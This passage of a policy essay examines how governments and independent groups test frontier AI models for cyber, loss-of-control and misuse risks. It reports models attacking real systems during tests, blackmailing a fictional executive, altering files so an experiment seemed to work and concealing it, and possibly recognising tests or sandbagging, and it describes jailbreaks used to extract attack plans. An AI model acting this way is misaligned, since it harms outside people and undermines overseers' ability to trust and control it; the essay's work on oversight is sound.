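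The framework has some large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short and that the order provides no new money. The White House has also excluded models whose weights anyone can download, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. These models have tended to be weaker, and UK AISI put them 6 to 10 months behind the frontier on cyber abilities in 2025. But, as with biology, testing before release matters most for them.

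### Who sets the threshold and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors because, in its view, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is slightly less clear than this suggests. The White House told three departments to build the benchmark and the NSA director to set the threshold after consulting other officials, but the order leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model qualifies. The NSA will probably do this too, since it has most of the expertise, so the objection is still valid. Consultation is a weak safeguard if the other officials depend on the NSA's analysis.

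The US government could publish a threshold for AI and keep the test tasks secret. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, compares the threshold with export controls in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). For decades the government has published figures such as the key length of encryption software, so that companies knew when the rules applied, while keeping its own assessment methods classified.

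OpenAI already publishes a threshold of this kind. A model reaches the company's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out that level. The definition is of no use to an attacker, but outsiders can compare it with results such as the one on Zero Energy.

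*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no sources for this, but it fits the administration's use of export controls against Fable 5 in June. If the report is right, developers face something close to a licensing system, even though the label is voluntary and the order says that it authorises no such system. That would make the case for published criteria much stronger, because developers cannot challenge a rule they have not seen.

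### The case for intelligence agencies

VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models. Tens of thousands of people work at its Maryland headquarters, some on highly classified tools. In May, CAISI lacked the technical staff and computing power of the big developers, according to Jessica Ji of Georgetown University (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

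The NSA's experience is useful for testing, as is its size. Its staff know which defences stop a skilled attacker, and they can compare a model's abilities with those of secret tools that civilian testers have never seen.

In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, and the NSA issued a public warning sooner than they expected. Few bodies other than the NSA employ enough codebreakers to judge such a claim quickly.

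A government can use this expertise without putting an intelligence agency in charge, as Britain has done. NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advised on Zero Energy and explained the results to the public, but UK AISI, a civilian institute, ran the test and published the numbers. An intelligence agency can contribute secret knowledge to a test's design while another body decides what to report. The Commerce Department's centre could work with the NSA in the same way if it had the money, though tests that use classified tools would still have to stay inside the NSA.

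### An agency that also attacks

The NSA gained its skills by breaking into foreign networks, which gives it a conflict of interest because that work requires flaws that nobody has fixed. According to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military organisation that conducts cyber operations. He has set up a task force across both to put commercial models on their most secret networks. The NSA is therefore judging models that its staff and Cyber Command want to use.

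Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a common operating system during a classified test. If the NSA tells the manufacturer, everyone who uses the system becomes safer, but Cyber Command loses a possible way into its targets. The NSA has faced this choice before, with a flaw in Microsoft Windows that it reportedly exploited for years until someone stole and leaked its tool. In 2017 attackers used that tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals.

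The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. Under a charter that the White House published in November 2017, an agency that learns of a previously unknown flaw submits it to a review board. About ten departments and agencies have seats, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the Treasury, the CIA and Defense, which includes the NSA. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence or law enforcement. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it has to reconsider the decision regularly.

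This answers part of the objection, because under the policy the NSA cannot lawfully decide alone. But the NSA serves as the board's secretariat, the deliberations are secret, and a president can change the policy without Congress. The charter also allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements such as nondisclosure agreements. Executive Order 14409 makes the government's access to new models subject to nondisclosure requirements meant to protect the developer's secrets. Unless the agreements say otherwise, they could also prevent a flaw found by the model from reaching the board.

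The number of flaws is a more practical problem. If a model finds 1,000 and the board spends ten minutes on each, the work takes about 167 hours, or about four working weeks. The board could review only the few flaws that an agency asks to keep, and the rest could go straight to the software's makers.

AI also makes it less valuable to keep a flaw secret. Suppose that other attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a given flaw. The chance that they find it within a year is 46%. If similar models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the chance within a year is 93%. These numbers are invented, but the chance would rise because a rival with a comparable model can run much the same search. If an American model can find a flaw in 30 days, keeping it secret for years has little value.

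The simplest remedy is to let the developer see every software flaw that its model finds in a government test and report it to the software's maker after a fixed delay. OpenAI disclosed the two flaws that Astra found in OpenAI's own testing this way, without a government board. Government testers could also send flaws to the new clearinghouse, whose purpose is to get them fixed, but the order does not require this. Either rule would have to exclude flaws in secret government systems, which the government is responsible for repairing anyway.

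### Keeping a model inside the test

Cyber testers also have to protect everyone outside the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had run one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nine were the Mythos 5 runs already mentioned, and the tenth was one of 79 runs with other models. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute found no resulting harm.

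It was one of several such incidents in 2026. OpenAI had disclosed a similar one a week earlier, and Anthropic later searched its own records for tests in which models had reached the internet. So the problem affects both private and public testers, including some with plenty of money and experience.

UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it. After the incident, it paused its riskiest cyber tests. It also tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. By 1 October, about two months after the pause, it could resume most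 of its testing. Because developers release new models so often, a two-month pause caused by weak containment also reduces a tester's coverage.

The institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but the configuration error still let models reach parts of the simulated network that should have been closed to them at the start. The mistake weakened the result but harmed nobody, because another barrier separated the range from the outside world. Testers should assume they will make such mistakes and never rely on a single setting to contain a model.

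A simulated internet can make cyber tests somewhat more realistic. In a UK AISI study, GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software projects in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The study touched no real systems, so the testers learned about the behaviour without exposing real developers to it.

In October, CISA and the NSA led the publication of voluntary guidance on securing test environments and on independent testing. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. A government could go further and make containment a condition of access to models with their safeguards off. Before a test starts, someone outside the test team should try to break out of the test environment. During the test,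 staff should watch the network traffic and be able to stop a run immediately.

Testers should also have to report any escape, even from a classified test. UK AISI published its account within a week of finding the problem, which let other testers look for the same weakness in their own systems. Such a report need not reveal the test questions or the model's methods.

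## Testing for loss of control

The models that reached real systems during cyber tests in 2026 had no attacker directing them. Loss of control is hard to test for because the possible attacker is the model itself, so testers have no human attacker to imitate. Cyber testers can copy what skilled hackers do, and biological testers can ask what a would-be attacker still needs to learn.

Testers need to know whether a model can cause serious harm on its own, and whether it tends to do so when it has a choice (its propensity). For example, a model may be able to sabotage a company's research but never try, or it may try and lack the skill to succeed.

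### Evidence inside the company

Little of this work requires classified knowledge. Companies hold most of the relevant confidential information, in training records, logs of earlier tests and the work that models do for their staff. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, argued in September 2026 that testing a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

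A company's most capable model may not be available to the public. Anthropic's August risk report covers models that existed on 15 July, the strongest of which was available only inside the company. By October, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express.

Preparing for an outside review can help a company find incidents that its own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The search overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for outside review, and then found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

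### How small groups came to lead

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that started testing Anthropic's models in 2022. The team had been working for about a year when UK AISI opened, and it became a separate charity in December 2023. Its work required people who understood language models, some computing power and a developer willing to grant access, but no weapons laboratory or security clearances. Donors could fund this work, so a small group could start without waiting for a government.

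Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that handles money and legal duties for a new project. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. Such a company can have shareholders and make a profit, but its directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. Apollo had told its charitable funders from the start that it might make this change.

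The change could help Apollo raise money and hire, but it also gives the company's owners a reason to care about contracts with developers. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The evidence above supports that idea, though Apollo could presumably earn money from it.

### What testers measure

METR's best-known measure of ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 12 hours, or about 70 minutes at an 80% success rate. Between 2019 and 2024, the time horizon of the best models doubled roughly every seven months.

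The two figures for Opus 4.6 also allow a rough estimate of its success rate on longer tasks. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time task length doubles. Going from 70 minutes to 12 hours takes about 3.4 doublings, and the log-odds fall from 1.39 (80% success) to 0 (50%), or about 0.41 per doubling. A 40-hour task is 1.7 doublings longer than a 12-hour one, so the model should succeed about a third of the time (1/(1 + e^0.72) ≈ 0.33).

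A short time horizon is reassuring because a model that can't stay on task for more than an hour cannot carry out a long plan against its developer, but a long time horizon shows only that the model might be able to. For covert sabotage, the 80% success threshold or an even stricter one is probably more relevant, since a single mistake could expose the model. The measure also gets harder to use as models improve, because testers need longer tasks and have to pay people to complete them.

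Testers usually look for deception or sabotage by giving a model a simulated job and an opportunity or motive to act against its instructions. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes two rounds of such tests. In a study of 16 models, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of one scenario, which the researchers had designed to leave it few alternatives.

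A follow-up in 2026 gave models simulated research work. Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised action in 19 of 20 runs of one scenario and concealed it in 11. In one run, it altered files so that an experiment seemed to work, without applying the change the experiment was meant to test.

A result of 19 out of 20 means the true rate in that scenario is very probably above 75%. But the researchers chose scenarios to find failures, so the result doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary work. Such tests can show that a behaviour exists and help developers study what triggers it, but they are much worse at showing that a behaviour is rare.

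Testers measure how well models can do AI research. This skill is not harmful in itself, but a model that speeds up the development of its successors leaves people less time to find problems, and dangerous abilities could arrive suddenly. Testers can give models research tasks to do alone, or measure how much faster people work with a model's help.

The second kind of study is running into a problem because participants hold back some of their tasks. METR's (2026) comparison requires software developers to do some tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. These are likely to be the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

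Red teamers can help test for loss of control by playing the part of the model. METR has red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. A monitor that misses deliberate misbehaviour by a human could also miss it in a model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Some of the text that models learn from describes earlier tests, which may help them recognise new ones. A simulated company may also look too tidy, or present an opportunity for wrongdoing too conveniently. A model that notices might behave well only because it is being watched. In a test of ability, it might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

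Anthropic reported in May that several newer Claude models never attempted blackmail in the original scenario, but acknowledged that the models might have recognised the test. Its August risk report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could distort their results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations that it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of runs, a tenth of the true rate, and would have a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 runs (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). If the model recognised every test, they would see no misbehaviour however many runs they did.

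A model can still behave badly when it believes it is being tested. In the four Claude incidents, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models attacked real systems.

Testers can build scenarios from real work, which leaves fewer clues that the model is being tested. They can examine the model's internals for signs that it has recognised a test, which requires white-box access. They can also check records of ordinary use, where the model had less evidence of being tested. All three methods depend on the developer's help, which is another reason so much of this work now takes place inside companies.

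### The October review of misalignment risk

In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models with harmful aims or tendencies of their own, from very low to low. Anthropic considers its models unlikely to be good at covert action, and very unlikely to have a severe, hidden misalignment that is present in every context. It also argues that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

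Jurkovic and colleagues assessed this argument by reading the internal version of the report. They ran no tests of their own and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, and these changes did not affect their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public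 version.

Weak abilities are a limited reason to think a model is safe, because they no longer apply once models improve. If they are the main reason, the next model needs a new assessment. The review covered models from July, and by the time it appeared in October, Anthropic had already trained stronger ones.

### The November review of research speed

How long the reassurance remains valid depends on how fast the models improve, which METR studied in a much larger project. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's progress has sped up and how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

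METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases.

METR's main method was to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It used an index in which Anthropic combines the results of many benchmarks. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

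METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project agreed with this estimate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have sped up by about 20% without AI.

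Anthropic staff who used the strongest internal model reported a far larger effect, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This could be consistent with progress only doubling in speed if AI helps with only part of the work. For example, if tasks that used to take about 55% of the time go 12 times as fast and the rest, such as waiting for an experiment to finish, go no faster, the whole process takes about half as long (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5). The staff may also have overestimated the effect, and the figure comes partly from informal polls.

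METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, which makes further acceleration a serious possibility. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions, disclose the cuts and explain which findings relied on the removed evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

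Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a fair point, but it also suits a company that would lose money if rivals learned its methods. McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

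### Influence without legal power

METR could not have compelled Anthropic to do any of this, but its reviews still changed what people outside the company knew. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of just under two, with the possibility that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

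The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed. METR's publication probably wasn't the only reason for the statement, because McCandlish had already promised a report on where the company stood.

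An earlier review led more directly to corrections. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models were not close to automating research. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this partly on its own tests of the model.

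In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR is no substitute for a regulator. It cannot stop a release, and a company that expects a damaging review can decline one. But METR is still some check on developers, because a company that wanted only praise would probably not have let it publish these two reviews. METR's November finding covers only Anthropic, so it does not show that other developers are moving more slowly.

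Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. It can still require narrow cuts, but can no longer veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets out criteria for evaluators, who should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence will be hard for evaluators who use Anthropic's offices and computers.

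Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) therefore wants outside groups to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge it themselves and see which evaluators are good. The November review did not meet this standard. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in came fairly close, in Cotra's view, although METR kept its prompts and code private.

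### What governments could add

UK AISI already does some of this testing, including the sabotage tests on four frontier models. It also researches how to control models that misbehave, and it works with METR. Like METR, it needs developers' permission. Its main advantages are stable funding, a larger technical staff and relationships with several developers, which let it run the same test on competing models.

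One objection is that governments would draw on the same few specialists as non-profits. If UK AISI grew by hiring half of METR, the world would gain little. Governments could also turn immature tests into official standards, and developers would then train their models to pass them. Both are good reasons for governments to fund research and publish what they find, without issuing pass or fail marks for now.

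There is still a good case for government testing here, despite the lack of classified material. Testing methods are unsettled, and two teams that reach different answers can learn from the disagreement, but at present there is often only one team. Governments could also read evidence that companies will not publish, since officials routinely handle trade secrets. A second group that had read METR's full 100 pages could at least say whether it drew the same conclusions.

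This testing would require a small staff. METR's November project took about 28 person-weeks, so repeating it twice a year at five developers would take 275 person-weeks, or roughly six people working full time. UK AISI could probably spare six people, but it would have to rely on the developers to open their records. The EU's AI Office has the legal power to demand information, but it would need to find six people able to interpret it.

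## Access to models and the handling of findings

Nearly every outside test of an unreleased model has needed the developer's permission. Testers can then find flaws, but a flaw stays dangerous until the developer fixes it or someone withholds the model.

### From agreement to publication

The US centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. The centre also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had updated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

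CAISI (now CAISSI) had completed at least 40 evaluations by that month, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", among other things, so a developer can decide for itself how to respond to a bad result.

The joint British and American testing of 2025 gives the best view of what happens after developers sign agreements with testing bodies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the testers early access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI received ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf, before its launch that July. The testers learned how the system worked and then attacked the released version. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, before the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Anthropic gave the two bodies several successive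 versions of its classifiers to attack before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The developers also supplied versions of their models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gave UK AISI a model with some of its guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off particular protections during the tests and stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts.

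Testers need far fewer attempts to find weaknesses if they can test each layer of protection separately. Suppose a product has three layers, and each stops 90% of attacks independently of the others. Only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three, so testers would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If they can test each layer alone, they need 29 attempts per layer for the same chance of getting past it. Real layers are not independent, since an attack that gets past one may get past them all, so UK AISI also tested the complete product.

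CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In certain circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but after more work it developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. If the test had ended a few days earlier, CAISI might have reported the flaws as harmless.

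CAISI reported the attack privately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to product changes, fixes to policy enforcement, or further training of OpenAI's classifiers. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI tested again after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

Retesting matters because a repair may block the reported attack but not close variants of it. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become much stronger. By the end of the testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alerts that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This result is useful, but it depends on OpenAI acting on the alerts and on the attacker not opening another account.

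When two teams attack the same safeguards, their results can also be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds ten, and four are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the flaws on the first team's list. If it found the same share of all flaws, there are about 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 18 and missed about 12. This estimate is probably low because both teams will tend to find the easy flaws. The two governments would have to compare their lists to make it, which is a good reason for joint tests.

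Publication was the last step, and the developers did most of it. Both companies described the work on their websites on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to those posts and added no findings of their own, so the public learned about the flaws from the companies themselves. Anthropic did disclose something unflattering, a recent universal jailbreak that it was still using to improve its safeguards.

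UK AISI published its own figures that December. The time its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Every system the institute tested remained vulnerable. If a jailbreak had previously taken ten minutes to find, a 40-fold rise would bring that to just under seven hours, still only about a working day for an expert team.

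### Mythos 5.1

This access depended on goodwill, as Britain found out in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations, all of them American. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company did not give the model to UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

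Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some British officials suspected the US government had asked for Britain to be denied access to Anthropic's new model, but could not confirm it. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to new models would affect Britain.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, and a senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier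 model. On 22 September, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The request reportedly covered these models too (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

UK AISI had kept some of its access. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release, which fits the stated policy if the Americans had tested Astra first. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test a range of models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. But Anthropic presented Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for biology and cybersecurity, two of the subjects UK AISI most needs to test.

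The White House soon dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but did not say whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. He was confident about access but told The Indian Express that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

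Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. If models' ability on software tasks doubles every 4.2 months, as UK AISI's figures imply, it grows by about a quarter in 41 days. One gap of this length is tolerable. The bigger worry is that Britain had no right to the models and regained access by requesting it.

The White House had a reasonable concern, since an earlier Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours. It makes sense to repair those vulnerabilities before sharing the model abroad, even with an ally. Giving the United States a head start with a fixed end date would meet that need. UK AISI could also test in parallel on computers in the United States, so the model never left the country.

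### Voluntary access or a legal duty

The 2025 tests are the best evidence for voluntary partnership. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI in response to what the testers found, and Anthropic shared documents listing known weaknesses. A law could not easily specify this kind of help in advance. A developer forced to cooperate might send every request through its lawyers and provide only black-box access to a finished model, which would satisfy the law but greatly weaken the test. Voluntary partners can also start work without waiting for a regulator to define which models are covered.

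However, those cases involved willing developers, and the public knows about them because both sides liked the results. A developer can refuse access to its most worrying model and still advertise its cooperation on the others. Testers who need the developer's permission to test its next model also have a reason to soften their findings.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Later that month, Narayan (2026) told another committee only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

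A British law would probably not have secured access to Mythos 5.1. Such laws normally apply to products offered in the country, and Anthropic was not offering this one outside the United States. Fining a company for obeying its own government would also be awkward. A British law would help more in ordinary cases, where a developer wants British customers but would rather avoid testing.

The EU has the strongest duty now in force. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they looked early for a suitable evaluator and could not find one. Many developers could end up using the second exception because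 there are so few evaluators.

California requires less. Under a 2025 law, large developers must publish a safety plan and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing its risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can disclose that and still release the model. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028, but the audit may easily miss a model released a month later.

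None of these rules clearly obliges a developer to tell the government about a flaw that a red team finds before release. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Its definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened, so a jailbreak found in a test would not normally count. The EU's duty to report serious incidents is limited in much the same way, although a developer there must still reduce the risk.

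The best arrangement would set minimum requirements by law and leave the rest to agreement. The law could entitle a public tester to a set period to test each new frontier model, access to a version without safeguards, and a written reply to every serious finding. Developers could then voluntarily offer the prototypes, internal documents and weekly meetings that made the 2025 tests productive. They would have good reason to, because testers who understand a system raise fewer false alarms.

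### Who can hold up a release

The testers who find a flaw usually have no power to delay the model. The table sets out who does.

| Who | Power over a release | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Can delay or withdraw any model it still controls | Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, after the US imposed export controls |
| UK AISI and CAISI | None; they report flaws and suggest repairs | Developers have repaired many of the flaws |
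| The White House and other US departments | Export controls and informal requests | The June controls; the September request about UK AISI |
| European Commission | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Formal requests for information since August 2026 |
| California | Cannot block a release under the 2025 law; can seek fines if a developer breaks its own safety plan | – |

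The American government has acted fastest and explained its actions least. The June controls ended after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro. In July the White House wanted a new OpenAI model to go first to government-approved organisations, according to Kommersant, citing *Politico*. An agreement signed after such episodes is still formally voluntary, but the developer knows that refusing could have consequences.

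The European Commission's power has a clearer legal basis but will be slower to use, because the Commission would normally request information and evaluate the model before ordering a restriction. In the earlier case of a tester who finds a flaw a week before launch, that process would barely have started by launch, and only the developer or the White House could act in time.

Requiring developers to act on findings could fill part of this gap without giving testers a veto. Once a public tester reported a serious flaw, the developer would have a few days to repair it, limit the release to trusted users, or explain in writing why neither was necessary. The tester who found the flaw would then check any repair. A developer should not be the only judge of its own fix, because it has a launch date to protect and tends to judge its own work favorably.

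### The covert test of four chatbots

A government can also test a model without asking its developer. In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tried to get attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users, and the developers did not know about the test. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

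The agency used surveys and web traffic data to pick the four products. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted somewhat by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators used techniques already in common use to get past the safeguards each time, and had usable information from each product in less than 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them largely viable.

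According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*, one of the plans had the wrong date for the event it was meant to coincide with, and others included inaccurate maps or missed physical barriers. GAO did not test every instruction.

The test also did not measure uplift, or how much the chatbots helped, because nobody attempted the same task without one. Investigators assembled the plans themselves and added outside sources and their own experience, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO says the information was not new but the chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. Without a controlled comparison, that time difference is a judgement. Anthropic raised this objection, and GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but considered it outside the scope of the investigation.

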